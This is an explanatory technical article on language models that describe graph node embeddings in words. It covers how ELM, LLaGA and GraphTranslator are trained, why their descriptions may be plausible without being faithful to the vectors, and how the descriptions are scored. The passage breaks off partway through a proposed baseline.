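# Natural-language descriptions of graph node embeddings as explanations of what a representation encodes

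## What is a node embedding, and what would it mean to explain one?

A node embedding is a vector, a list of numbers, that a trained model uses to represent one node of a graph. The node may be a scientific paper, a product in a shop or a user of a website, and the vector often has a hundred or more entries. Other programs use these vectors to predict a paper's subject or recommend a product, but a person can learn almost nothing by looking at the numbers. Since 2023, researchers have trained language models to take a node embedding as input and describe the node in ordinary words, and some have presented the description as an explanation of the vector. To judge whether it is one, we need to know what information the vector contains, which depends on how it was computed.

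### Graphs with text on their nodes

A graph consists of nodes and edges, and each edge joins two nodes. A node's neighbours are the nodes it shares an edge with, and its degree is the number of neighbours it has. In a text-attributed graph, every node also has a text. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Learning on Graphs* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2023) gives ogbn-arxiv as its example. Each node in ogbn-arxiv is a computer science paper from the preprint server arXiv, its text is the paper's title and abstract, and an edge means that one paper cites the other. The usual task is to predict the labels of some nodes from the labels of others. In ogbn-arxiv, the labels are subject areas such as computer vision.

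Four graphs appear very often in this literature. The sizes below come from *Open Graph Benchmark* (Hu, Fey and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the two graphs whose names begin with "ogbn", and from *GNN-as-Judge* (2026), which also uses a much smaller subset of the shopping graph.

| Graph | Nodes | Edges | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 machine learning papers | 5,429 | 7 topics |
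| PubMed | 19,717 papers on diabetes | 44,338 | 3 kinds of diabetes |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 computer science papers | 1,166,243 | 40 subject areas |
| ogbn-products | 2,449,029 Amazon products | 61,859,140 | 47 categories |
| ogbn-products (subset) | 54,025 Amazon products | 74,420 | 47 categories |

An edge in the shopping graph joins two products that customers buy together. A product in the subset has fewer than three neighbours on average, compared with about fifty in the full graph, so a result on one may not carry over to the other.

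Cora needs some care too. The common version came with no readable text, and *TAGLAS* (2024) reports that Chen and colleagues had to collect the titles and abstracts again. Hu and colleagues cite a finding that 42% of Cora's nodes leak information between their features and their labels. They also class Cora as a citation network, while *TAGLAS* describes its edges as joining papers that other papers cite together. This difference may not affect a classifier, but it matters for any description that mentions what a paper cites.

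### Vectors made from links alone

Some methods build embeddings without looking at the nodes' contents. The best known uses random walks. A walk starts at a node, moves to a random neighbour, then to a random neighbour of that one, and goes on like this for a fixed number of steps. *DeepWalk* (2014) treats each walk as a sentence and each node as a word, and hands the "sentences" to skip-gram, an algorithm for learning word vectors. Park and Neville (2023), in *Generating Post-hoc Explanations for Skip-gram-based Node Embeddings*, write the objective as

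$$\max_f \sum_{v} \log \Pr\big(N(v)\mid f(v)\big),$$

where $f(v)$ is the vector of node $v$ and $N(v)$ is the set of nodes that turn up near $v$ on the walks. The probability of meeting a node $u$ near $v$ grows with the dot product of a vector for $u$ and a vector for $v$. Nodes whose walks pass through the same part of the graph therefore end up with similar vectors.

Matrix factorization does something similar for film ratings. The ratings form a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, and most of the cells are empty. The method gives every user $i$ a vector $p_i$ and every film $j$ a vector $q_j$, and adjusts them until $p_i \cdot q_j$ is close to user $i$'s rating of film $j$ wherever that rating exists. Two films get similar vectors if the same people liked and disliked them.

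Neither method uses the text, so replacing the abstract of a Cora paper with unrelated text would not change its DeepWalk vector. The vector may still carry a good deal of information about the paper's topic, because papers tend to link to papers on the same topic, a tendency known as homophily. But a description that names the topic can then be right only because of which other papers the paper is linked to.

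These vectors also can't be read entry by entry because rotating all the user and film vectors in the same way leaves every dot product unchanged, so the rotated vectors fit the ratings equally well. Training determines how the vectors are positioned relative to one another, so a single entry in a film's vector has no meaning of its own.

### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network (GNN) uses the links and the contents together. It starts from a feature vector for each node and repeatedly mixes it with those of the neighbours, a procedure called message passing. In the notation of Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, layer $k$ computes

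$$a_v^{(k)} = \text{AGGREGATE}\big(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\big), \qquad h_v^{(k)} = \text{COMBINE}\big(h_v^{(k-1)}, a_v^{(k)}\big).$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of $v$'s neighbours, and $h_v^{(0)}$ is $v$'s feature vector. The first step combines the neighbours' vectors into a single vector, for instance their mean, and the second merges that with $v$'s current vector. After $k$ layers, a node's vector depends on nodes up to $k$ edges away. The vector after the last layer is the node embedding.

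The input features have usually lost some information before the GNN processes them. In ogbn-arxiv, each paper's features are the average of the 128-dimensional vectors for the words in its title and abstract, which discards word order. Chen and colleagues got good results by replacing such features with the output of a sentence-embedding model, which encodes the text as a whole.

In baselines that Hu and colleagues ran in 2020, a plain neural network that used only a paper's own features predicted the right subject area for 55.5% of the test papers in ogbn-arxiv. A graph convolutional network, a standard GNN that also uses the features of neighbouring papers, was right for 71.7%. On ogbn-products the figures were 61.1% and 75.6%. Better text features would likely narrow the gap, but a node's embedding in these graphs is still to a large extent about other nodes.

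### Two nodes, one vector

To see what follows for descriptions, suppose that each paper has two features, the share of its vocabulary that belongs to learning theory and the share that belongs to neural networks. Both are among the seven topics that *Preference-driven Knowledge Distillation for Few-shot Node Classification* (2025) lists for Cora. Suppose also that a single-layer GNN averages a node's own features with the mean of its neighbours' features.

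Node A is a pure theory paper with features (1, 0). It has two neighbours, both pure neural network papers with features (0, 1). Its embedding is

$$\tfrac12(1,0) + \tfrac12(0,1) = (0.5,\ 0.5).$$

Node C is a mixed paper with features (0.5, 0.5), and all its neighbours are mixed in the same way. Its embedding is

$$\tfrac12(0.5,0.5) + \tfrac12(0.5,0.5) = (0.5,\ 0.5).$$

Papers A and C differ, and so do their neighbours, but their vectors are identical. A verbalizer is a language model that receives a vector and writes a description of it. If it receives only the vector, its input is the same for A and C, so a correct description has to fit both. "This paper and its neighbours, taken together, are half theory and half neural networks" fits both. "A theory paper surrounded by neural network papers" is true of A but false of C, and nothing in the vector indicates which paper it came from.

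Different layers lose different information. Navuluru, Das and colleagues (2026) write several architectures in one notation in *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation*, which makes these differences easy to check. GraphSAGE, a widely used GNN, keeps a node's own features alongside the mean of its neighbours' features. Before the learned weights are applied, this gives (1, 0, 0, 1) for A and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) for C, so GraphSAGE can tell them apart. But it would compute the same vector for A if A had two hundred neural network neighbours instead of two, because a mean keeps proportions but not counts, as Xu and colleagues proved. Summing the neighbours' features keeps the counts. In an experiment on sorting whole Reddit graphs into two classes, Xu and colleagues gave every node the same features, so that only the structure could help. Networks that took means scored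 50.0%, no better than guessing, and a network that took sums scored 92.4%.

Near ties between embeddings are more likely than exact ones. Xu and colleagues point out that the mean loses no more information than the sum when features are varied and seldom repeat, and thousands of real abstracts are varied. But two papers that differ to a reader can still have embeddings that are very close together, and a description can then distinguish them only as finely as the embeddings do.

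### The node, the embedding and the prediction

"Explaining a node embedding" can mean at least three things, which the example of A and C helps distinguish. A text may explain the node, for example by describing A as a theory paper among neural network papers, which anyone with access to the graph can confirm. It may explain the embedding, in which case it should contain only what (0.5, 0.5) determines. Or it may explain a prediction that another program makes from the embedding. If a classifier outputs "theory" whenever the first entry exceeds 0.4, then the first entry alone explains its output for A, although the embedding also contains the second entry.

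Most work on explaining graph models has dealt with predictions. Feature attribution, for example, scores parts of the input by their influence on a model's output. Park and Neville note that the well-known tools of this kind assume a GNN trained on labels, so they do not fit DeepWalk, which has no labels and predicts no class. To explain the embedding, Park and Neville instead rewire the edges of one node, recompute all the vectors, and count how many of each node's nearest neighbours in the vector space have changed. The explanation consists of the nodes whose rewiring causes the most change, typically those that bridge two clusters.

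*Generating Human Understandable Explanations for Node Embeddings* (Shafi, Chatterjee and Eliassi-Rad, 2024) explains a single vector more directly, by scoring each of its entries against properties that people understand, such as the node's degree or how densely its neighbours link to one another. It also changes the training so that fewer properties attach to each entry, which lowers link prediction performance by at most 2% on average. The paper's toy example shows a problem that also applies to text explanations. Two nodes in different clusters got nearly the same explanation when the list of properties included only structural ones like degree, and different explanations once it included distances to chosen landmark nodes. This kind of explanation can contain only what is on the list. Free text is appealing because nobody has to draw up the list beforehand, but the text can also mention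 properties that the vector doesn't encode.

### Plausible and faithful

The terms "plausible" and "faithful" help to name this danger. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) adopts both terms from earlier work and argues that researchers must keep them apart. The paper's definition of faithfulness was meant for a model's decisions. An embedding is a stored vector and does not reason, so the definition needs adjusting. A description of an embedding is faithful if its content matches what the embedding encodes.

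They single out text from a generator trained on human-supplied texts as an explanation with no guarantee of faithfulness. A verbalizer trained on human-written titles and abstracts is very nearly such a generator. They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgement or human-made reference answers, since both measure plausibility. This is awkward for node descriptions, because the obvious way to grade one is to compare it with the node's own text. That comparison gives "a theory paper" a good score for A, although the vector does not support it. The faithful description, "half theory, half neural networks", looks like a mistake to anyone reading A's abstract.

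Another of their criteria closely fits the example, since it counts a method as unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs and outputs. They add that probably no method can be perfectly faithful, and that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers must rely on indirect tests whose results can differ across tasks and models.

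### Why a language model can take in a foreign vector

A language model can take a node embedding as input because it computes with vectors from the start. *Graph2text or Graph2token* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then looks up a vector for each token, called a word vector, in a large table. Every later step is arithmetic that works on any vector of the right length, whether or not it is in the table. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) calls an arbitrary vector used in place of a word a "soft token". Word vectors in the Llama family have between 2,048 and 16,384 entries, so a node embedding of 128 numbers first goes through a projector, a small trained network that maps it into the space of the word vectors.

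There is good evidence that a language model can produce sensible output from a vector supplied directly as input, although being able to process the vector does not guarantee this. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, steered a language model to new tasks by training a few input vectors and leaving the model unchanged. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, tuned a single input vector for each passage until Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce the passage from it, for passages of up to 1,568 tokens with at least 99% of the tokens correct. One input vector can therefore hold as much text as several abstracts, so if a node's description lacks detail, the vector's capacity is unlikely to be the reason.

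Kuratov and colleagues made their vectors specifically for the language model, whereas a node embedding comes from a different model. The closest parallel is with images. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) trained only a small projector between an image model and a language model and got reasonable captions. They also examined what the image vectors resemble inside the language model, both in these systems and in ready-made ones. Only 32% of the image vectors had a nearest match that fitted the image when compared with the table of word vectors, but 68% did when compared with the vectors that the language model computes for words within a sentence. A projected vector can therefore take a word's place without being close to any word in the table.

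## How is a language model trained to describe a node embedding?

A verbalizer learns from pairs, each consisting of a node's vector and a text about that node. The vector passes through a projector into a prompt, next to an instruction such as "describe this paper", and training adjusts the weights so that the text becomes a more probable continuation. This text is the target. With $z_v$ for the vector of node $v$, $t_v$ for its target and $P$ for the projector, training minimises

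$$-\sum_v \log p\big(t_v \mid \text{instruction},\ P(z_v)\big).$$

Apart from the vector in the prompt, this is how researchers fine-tune language models for any other writing task.

Three systems from 2023 and 2024, ELM, LLaGA and GraphTranslator, established the basic approach. Yu and colleagues distinguish methods that write a graph out in words from methods that turn it into tokens, and all three systems use tokens. Each produces a few fluent sentences about a film, a paper or a person, but they start from very different vectors, so the sentences may be meant to describe different things.

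### ELM: films and the people who rate them

*Demystifying Embedding Spaces using Large Language Models* (Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Embedding Language Model (ELM), the earliest of the three. ELM is meant to let people ask questions in plain language about an embedding, even one that doesn't correspond to an existing item, such as the point halfway between the embeddings of two films.

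The paper's main data set, MovieLens 25M, contains 25 million ratings that 162,541 users gave to 62,423 films. These ratings form a graph, although the paper doesn't use graph terms. Users and films are the nodes, and each rating is an edge between a user and a film.

The paper uses two kinds of vector. Matrix factorization fits the user vectors to the ratings alone, so a user's vector is a node embedding made only from links. Each film's vector is the average of a text encoder's outputs for plot descriptions and reviews, with no ratings included. ELM's 24 film tasks all use these text vectors, so they involve no graph. Only the user profiles, which a separately trained model generates, describe vectors learned from a graph.

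ELM's projector, which the paper calls an adapter, is a two-layer network. It maps a film's vector to a single vector the same size as the language model's word vectors, which replaces the film's title in the prompt. ELM never receives the title. The tasks include summarizing the plot, writing a positive or negative review, pitching the film to a producer, inventing a funnier version and comparing two films.

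The language model is a small version of Google's PaLM 2. Training first updates only the adapter, then every weight, including the language model's. For the film tasks, these two stages lasted 20,000 and 300,000 steps.

Tennenholtz and colleagues found the first stage essential and used a toy task to show why. The model had to output "one" for the vector (1, 0) and "two" for the vector (0, 1), with no other text in the prompt. When they trained all the weights together from the start, the model still gave one fixed word after more than 100,000 steps. When they trained the adapter first, the model learned the task in fewer than 1,000 steps. A model that always outputs "one" produces a valid English word and is right half the time without using the vector.

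In the second stage, the language model trains for 300,000 steps on film plots and reviews, so it can learn a lot about films. Some of what it later writes about an embedding may therefore come from its own weights rather than from the embedding.

### LLaGA: a neighbourhood as a sequence

*LLaGA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses Cora, PubMed, ogbn-arxiv and ogbn-products, the four graphs from the table in the previous section. LLaGA, short for Large Language and Graph Assistant, turns a node's surroundings into a sequence of vectors and places the whole sequence in the prompt. It has two methods for building the sequence, which the paper calls templates.

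The Neighborhood Detail Template gives every neighbour its own place. It builds a tree with the node at the root, a fixed number of randomly chosen neighbours below it, and the same number of neighbours below each of those. Where a node has too few neighbours, placeholders fill the gaps. Suppose node P has the neighbours Q, R and S. Q also has a link to T, and S has links to U and V. With three places per node, the sequence is

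$$P;\quad Q,\ R,\ S;\quad P,\ T,\ \varnothing;\quad P,\ \varnothing,\ \varnothing;\quad P,\ U,\ V,$$

where $\varnothing$ is a placeholder. P turns up four times because it is also a neighbour of its own neighbours. In the experiments each node had ten places, which makes a sequence of 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 vectors.

Each vector in the sequence has two parts. The first is the output of a text encoder $\phi$ for the text $x_{v_i}$ of the node in that place, or zeros for a placeholder. The second is a code $U_i$ for the place itself:

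$$h_{v_i} = \phi(x_{v_i}) \,\Vert\, U_i \quad\text{or, for a placeholder,}\quad h_{v_i} = \mathbf{0} \,\Vert\, U_i,$$

where $\Vert$ means that one list of numbers follows the other. The codes come from the eigenvectors of the tree's Laplacian matrix,

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} A_{\text{tree}} D^{-1/2} = U^{T}\Lambda U,$$

in which $A_{\text{tree}}$ records which places in the tree are joined and $D$ how many connections each place has. The tree always has the same shape, so the codes are the same for every node of every graph. The code that Chen, Zhao and colleagues released simply loads them from a file, one file for each template size. They tell the language model where in the tree a vector belongs, and nothing about the particular node.

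The Hop-Field Overview Template replaces the individual neighbours with averages. It starts from the node's own text vector, $h_v^0 = \phi(x_v)$, and then computes

$$h_v^i = \frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u^{i-1}.$$

$h_v^1$ is the average of the neighbours' text vectors, $h_v^2$ is the average of the neighbours' averages, and so on. The experiments used four such hop embeddings. This resembles message passing in a GNN but has no trained weights.

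A simple averaging GNN gave papers A and C from the previous section the same vector, but the Hop-Field template distinguishes them. Its sequence begins with (1, 0) and (0, 1) for A, and with (0.5, 0.5) twice for the mixed paper C, so the language model could correctly describe A as a theory paper among neural network papers. Because the template uses means, it doesn't show how many neighbours A has. The Neighborhood Detail Template would distinguish two neighbours from ten, because placeholders mark the empty places, but it wouldn't show how many there are beyond ten.

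A projector then maps each vector of the sequence into the space of the word vectors. This projector is the only part of LLaGA that training changes. The language model, Vicuna-7B, and the text encoder stay as they were. Training looks for projector weights $\theta$ that achieve

$$\max_\theta\ p\big(X_{\text{answer}} \mid X_{\text{graph}}, X_{\text{question}}, X_{\text{system}}\big),$$

where $X_{\text{graph}}$ is the projected sequence and $X_{\text{system}}$ is Vicuna's standard opening message. The general version of LLaGA learns three tasks on all four graphs at once. It names the category of a node, predicts whether two nodes have a link, and answers the request "Please describe the center node", which the sequence follows.

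Chen, Zhao and colleagues present the answers to this request as interpretations of node embeddings and as insight into the logic behind graph-based predictions. But LLaGA describes a text encoder's output, supplemented with fixed position codes or plain averages. There is no GNN between the graph and the language model, so the answers can at most explain what a text encoder retains about a node and its surroundings, not what a GNN has learned.

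Even the surrounding nodes may matter little for the description. When Chen, Zhao and colleagues left out the templates and supplied only the node's own vector, accuracy at naming the subject area of papers in ogbn-arxiv dropped only from about 76% to 74%. The experiment tested classification, not description, but it suggests that LLaGA relies mostly on the node's own text vector when it names a category.

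The default text encoder makes this less surprising. It comes from *SimTeG* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which first fine-tunes a language model to predict the labels of a graph's nodes from their texts, then averages its last-layer outputs to get each node's vector. (*SimTeG* can also fine-tune the model to predict links.) For ogbn-arxiv, the resulting vectors separate the subject areas much more clearly than those from the same encoder without fine-tuning. If LLaGA receives such a vector and writes that a paper belongs to computer vision, it recovers information that the encoder was fine-tuned to capture.

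### GraphTranslator: reading a trained GNN

*GraphTranslator* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to explaining a graph model. It starts from a trained, frozen GraphSAGE model with two layers, each of which samples ten neighbours. The model learned to distinguish linked pairs of nodes from unlinked ones, without subject labels. GraphTranslator describes this model's output vector $z_v$, which is therefore a node embedding in the full sense of the term. The vector contains whatever about a paper and its neighbourhood helps to predict citations.

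The researchers used two graphs, ogbn-arxiv and a network of 980,000 users of the shopping platform Taobao. In the Taobao network, the edges are social connections and the text consists of records of searches and purchases.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues use a larger module, the Translator, instead of a small projector because they doubted that a simple projection could extract the complex information in a node embedding or work well for new nodes. The Translator is built on the language model BERT and modelled on BLIP-2, a system that connects images to language models. It has 32 query tokens, which are trained vectors that are the same for every node. The query tokens exchange information with one another and draw information from the embedding $z_v$ through attention. The Translator then outputs 32 vectors $h_{v,1}, \dots, h_{v,32}$, each containing information from $z_v$.

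In the first stage of training the final language model plays no part. The Translator learns from pairs of an embedding and a target text, with three objectives at once:

- The contrastive objective makes an embedding's output similar to its own text and dissimilar to the texts of other nodes. A text encoder condenses the text $t_v$ into a vector $\tilde t_v$, and the similarity of the pair is that of the best match among the 32 outputs, $\max_i \text{sim}(h_{v,i}, \tilde t_v)$.
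- The generative objective trains the module to write $t_v$ itself, word by word. The only information about the node available for this is what the query tokens have drawn from $z_v$.
- The matching objective trains a classifier to decide whether an embedding and a text belong together. It scores each of the 32 outputs with the text and averages the scores.

In the second stage, a linear layer converts the 32 outputs to the size of the word vectors of ChatGLM2-6B, a Chinese and English language model. The outputs go into the model's prompt with an instruction, which for ogbn-arxiv asks for a summary of the paper and of the papers it cites. Training makes the target text more probable, as in ELM and LLaGA, but changes only the Translator and the linear layer. Both stages used 90,941 pairs for ogbn-arxiv and 274,168 for Taobao. The full system sorted 28% of papers correctly into 40 subject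 areas, compared with 17% without the first stage and 8% without the second.

*From Nodes to Narratives* (2025) also projects a trained GNN's embeddings into a prompt to explain that GNN. But the prompt includes the node's text too, so a correct statement about the node's topic may come from that text rather than the embedding.

### Where the target texts come from

The targets decide what a verbalizer learns to write, and the three systems obtain them in quite different ways.

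| | Vector described | Parts that training changes | Source of the target texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM, films | Text encoder's output for plots and reviews | Adapter, then the whole language model | A larger language model, given the film's title |
| ELM, users | Vector fitted to ratings alone | Adapter, then the whole language model | A larger language model, given ten rated films |
| LLaGA | Text encoder's outputs with position codes, or their averages over neighbours | Projector | The node's label and its own text |
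| GraphTranslator | Output of a trained GraphSAGE | Translator and linear layer | A language model, given the texts of the node and its neighbours |

LLaGA's target descriptions are filled in from a fixed template, so nobody has to write them. Each one states that the center node represents a paper or product in a certain domain, and then what it is about. The domain is the node's label, and the rest comes from the node's own text. The template includes nothing about the node's neighbours. LLaGA may receive up to 110 vectors about them, but training rewards using these vectors only when they help predict the center node's label or text.

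GraphTranslator's targets come from a component called the Producer, which is ChatGLM2-6B with a series of instructions. For a paper in ogbn-arxiv, it first summarizes the title and abstract and lists five keywords. Then it summarizes the topics of the sampled neighbours. Finally it works out from the two summaries what the paper and its neighbours have in common. The target is the three parts put together,

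$$t_v = \{t_v^{s},\ t_v^{N(v)},\ t_v^{c}\}.$$

This imitates the way GraphSAGE combines a node with its neighbours, so Zhang, Fan and colleagues describe the result as an outline of the information in the embedding. However, the Producer works from the texts and the general idea that GNNs make nodes resemble their neighbours, without receiving the embedding itself. It also leaves out the neighbours' neighbours, which GraphSAGE's second layer draws on. The same language model, ChatGLM2-6B, later serves as the verbalizer, so GraphTranslator learns to reproduce from a vector what that model would write after reading the abstracts.

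For ELM's film tasks, a larger version of PaLM 2 generated each training target from a film's title and an instruction, such as to describe the plot without using the name. The targets therefore draw largely on what the larger model had learned about each film in training, and some of that information is unlikely to be in a vector made from plots and reviews. For example, one sample target comparing *Broken* (2012) with *Starred Up* (2013) mentions that both are rated 7.3 on the film website IMDb.

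The user profiles are further removed from their vectors. For each user, Tennenholtz and colleagues picked five films the user had rated highly and five the user had rated poorly. They asked the larger model for ten bullet points about a person with these tastes. A user's vector reflects all of that user's ratings, about 154 on average, whereas the profile reflects only ten. The sample profile includes the claim that the viewer appreciates a good soundtrack, although the model received only a list of titles.

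In a further experiment with Amazon's clothing, shoes and jewelry, some targets were real product descriptions and customer reviews, but the larger model again wrote the user profiles. One profile gives the user's shoe size, but both reviews printed beside it are about a hat. A verbalizer trained on this profile learns to state a shoe size that may well be invented.

None of the training targets in the three systems came from examining the vector. Tennenholtz and colleagues acknowledge in passing that although their method does not in principle require knowing which item $v$ a vector belongs to, "in practice, one will use v to form target output training sequences".

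If Zhang, Fan and colleagues had left their GraphSAGE model's weights at random values instead of training it, every embedding would be different and much less useful for predicting links, but the text of the targets would be the same. LLaGA's targets would also be the same with any other text encoder. ELM is a small exception. Some of its tasks compare a film with its nearest neighbour in the vector space, so the vectors determine which two films the text is about, but the larger model still wrote the comparison from the two titles.

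All the targets are about the entity the vector stands for, such as a film, paper or person. They are true of that entity if the label is correct and the language model that wrote them made no mistakes.

### What this training rewards

For text encoders, the distinction between describing a node and describing its vector may matter little in practice. If a vector contains nearly everything in a node's text, a true description of the node is also a true description of the vector. Tennenholtz and colleagues describe a film's input vector as the embedding of the ground-truth text, which suggests that the vector and the target text overlap a great deal. This argument is weaker for GraphSAGE embeddings, which mix a paper's information with that of its neighbours, and weakest for user vectors, which contain no text.

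A verbalizer cannot distinguish papers A and C if it receives only their shared embedding, (0.5, 0.5). Suppose that of every hundred training papers with this embedding, seventy are like A, with the target "a theory paper", and thirty are like C, with the target "a mixed paper". The loss is lowest when the verbalizer assigns these texts probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. If it then writes the more probable text, it will describe C as a theory paper without indicating any uncertainty.

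The faithful description, "half theory, half neural networks", never appears in the targets, so training drives its probability towards zero. The verbalizer learns to guess the entity, but we wanted it to report what the vector determines.

The same thing happens with any detail that the targets mention but the vector does not determine. For example, given the vector halfway between *I, Robot* and *Forrest Gump*, ELM wrote a complete plot for an imaginary film set in South Carolina in 1983, in which a man named Charlie Baileygates repairs a robot called Harry. The robot and the kind-hearted hero plausibly reflect the two films, but it is hard to see how an average of two vectors could determine the hero's surname. ELM supplied this sort of detail because all the targets for this task were plots that contained it.

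None of this means that the verbalizer can ignore the vector. When LLaGA has to describe a node, the prompts for two papers in the same graph differ only in their graph tokens. If it describes papers it has never seen better than a generic text would, the information must come from those tokens. This can be stated more exactly. The average loss cannot fall below

$$H(t \mid z) = H(t) - I(t;z),$$

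where $H(t)$ measures how unpredictable the targets are and $I(t;z)$ how much information they share with the vectors. To come near this limit, the verbalizer must use all of the shared information.

Training does not penalize a verbalizer for leaving out a property that the vector encodes but no target text mentions. Zhang, Fan and colleagues list this among the limitations of GraphTranslator, since node embeddings contain information about the graph's structure, such as a node's degree, that the Producer's texts omit. GraphTranslator's failure to mention degree is therefore no evidence that the embedding lacks it.

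The words of a target also differ in how much they depend on the vector. The opening words of LLaGA's targets are the same for every paper. In a phrase like "the traveling salesman problem", the last two words are easy to guess from the ones before.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models with Reconstructive Graph Instruction Tuning*, turn this into a general criticism of training on text alone. Two of them also worked on GraphTranslator. They write the contribution of the graph tokens to the next word $x_t$ as

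$$I(x_t; s^G \mid s_{<t}) = I(x_t; s^G) + I(x_t; s_{<t} \mid s^G) - I(x_t; s_{<t}),$$

where $s^G$ stands for the language model's internal states at the graph tokens and $s_{<t}$ for those at the earlier words. The first term on the right measures the direct connection between graph and word, and the second measures how well the text predicts itself. They argue that ordinary training mainly improves the second term, so that the model leans on the text and underuses the graph.

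The equation alone doesn't prove this, because training rewards the left-hand side as a whole, however it comes about. But *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting* (Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that graph tokens can end up carrying almost no information. In a related system, G-Retriever, the graph tokens were nearly identical for all inputs, and a constant token worked just as well. The same collapse is less likely when LLaGA is asked for a description, because that prompt doesn't include the graph in words, as G-Retriever's does.

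As a remedy, Zhang, Wang and colleagues add a second loss for reconstructing the graph information from the language model's outputs at the graph tokens. Unlike the targets of the three earlier systems, this loss tests whether the model has kept the information it received. But it applies to the model's internal states, not its sentences, so a model could keep a node's features perfectly and still write a description that they don't support.

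Training on targets that describe the vector itself would be more direct, but writing them would require already knowing what the vector encodes, which is what the description was supposed to tell us. In an appendix, Tennenholtz and colleagues outline a way to train ELM without target descriptions. ELM would write a text, a program would turn the text back into a vector, and the reward would depend on how close this vector is to the original. For a user profile, the reward would depend on how well the text predicts the user's ratings. They give the equations but report no results.

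## How closely do the descriptions match the nodes?

Researchers have mostly graded node descriptions by comparing them with the nodes' texts, so the scores measure how well a verbalizer predicts a node's text from its vector.

### LLaGA's scores

Chen, Zhao and colleagues scored LLaGA's descriptions in two ways. First, they encoded each generated description and the true one with Sentence-BERT (SBERT), a text encoder that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, and measured how similar the two vectors were. As a baseline, they took the average similarity between the true descriptions of randomly chosen pairs of nodes. Second, they measured the share of generated descriptions that contain the full name of the node's correct label.

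The table gives the results for the general version of LLaGA with the Hop-Field Overview Template. The last column gives the same model's accuracy when it is prompted only to classify the node.

| Graph | Similarity, two random true descriptions | Similarity, generated and true description | Correct label in description | Correct label when classifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ogbn-arxiv | 0.22 | 0.62 | 75.49% | 75.01% |
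| ogbn-products | 0.15 | 0.52 | 84.60% | 82.07% |
| PubMed | 0.49 | 0.69 | 94.27% | 94.45% |
| Cora | 0.32 | 0.65 | 86.90% | 87.82% |

LLaGA clearly recovers a lot of information from the vectors. It picks the right subject area out of 40 for about three quarters of the papers in ogbn-arxiv, which would be impossible if it wrote much the same description for every paper. The other quarter of the descriptions give a wrong subject area, but they sound just as certain because they follow the same fixed sentence pattern.

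The last two columns are nearly equal, except for a gap of 2.5 points on ogbn-products. The simplest explanation is that LLaGA makes the same prediction in both tasks and puts it in a longer sentence for the description. Similar totals don't prove this, since the two tasks could go wrong on different nodes, and only a node-by-node comparison would settle it. If it does make the same prediction, the label in a description is a classifier's output and can't also explain that output. Chen, Zhao and colleagues take the high label accuracy as support for the precision of the generated text, but label accuracy doesn't test the part of the description after the label.

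LLaGA gets much less from the vectors on an unfamiliar graph. After training on descriptions of papers in ogbn-arxiv and PubMed, it sorted Cora's papers into seven topics with 34.7% accuracy from the vectors alone. That is well above guessing, but accuracy rose to 59.6% when the prompt also included the paper's text. When Chen, Zhao and colleagues trained it on all three citation graphs and tested it on the 47 categories of ogbn-products, accuracy was 13.9% from the vectors alone and 43.8% with the text added.

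### Three published descriptions

Chen, Zhao and colleagues print three of LLaGA's descriptions of papers in ogbn-arxiv. The first paper is "Real time hand gesture detection and classification using convolutional neural networks". LLaGA correctly assigned it to computer vision and described it as being about "learning to detect and recognize hand gestures using convolutional neural networks". This description is very close to the title, but it omits the real-time requirement and everything the abstract adds, such as the limits on memory and power.

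The second paper uses graph convolutional networks for the travelling salesman problem, and LLaGA's description gave the correct label, method and problem. One could not guess either paper's topic from "computer vision" or "machine learning", so the vectors for at least these two papers must have carried more than the subject area.

The third is "Inverse boosting pruning trees for depression detection on twitter", which is labelled machine learning. LLaGA assigned it to social and information networks and described it as "predicting suicide risk using social media data". Chen, Zhao and colleagues call this different from the true label but reasonable. The description is related to the paper, as the abstract mentions suicide and proposes to detect depression from people's behaviour online. But detecting depression isn't the same as predicting suicide risk, and the description omits the pruned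 trees, which are probably why the paper was labelled machine learning.

They also say that LLaGA's descriptions support such alternative labels. However, a language model writes from left to right, and LLaGA's descriptions begin with the label. Once the model has written "Social and Information Networks", it is more likely to continue with text about social media than about pruning trees. Agreement between the label and the rest of the sentence is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

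It is also unclear why the description mentions suicide risk. The vector may have retained the abstract's mention of suicide, the paper's neighbours may be about suicide, or the language model may have associated suicide with depression and social media. The description and its similarity to the true text would be the same in each case. A short summary that is entirely true can also get the same similarity score as a fuller one that is partly false.

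### A harder baseline than two random papers

The random-pair baseline is easy to beat because two random papers from ogbn-arxiv usually belong to different subject areas. Suppose a verbalizer could identify only that a paper was about computer vision, and always output the abstract of some other computer vision paper. That abstract would probably mention images and neural networks, so it would very likely score above 0.22 on average, even though it would contain nothing specific to the paper being described.

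PubMed gives a rough idea of how much a shared topic raises similarity. All its papers are about diabetes, and two random ones have a similarity of 0.49. LLaGA's gain over the baseline is 0.21 on PubMed, compared with 0.40 on ogbn-arxiv. Shared labels also raise similarity, because the true descriptions include them. PubMed has only three labels, so at least a third of random pairs share one.

We can split the gain into two parts. Let $s_{\text{own}}$ be the average similarity between a description and the text of its own node, $s_{\text{label}}$ the average similarity between the description and the texts of other nodes with the same label, and $s_{\text{random}}$ the average similarity between the description and the texts of random nodes. Then

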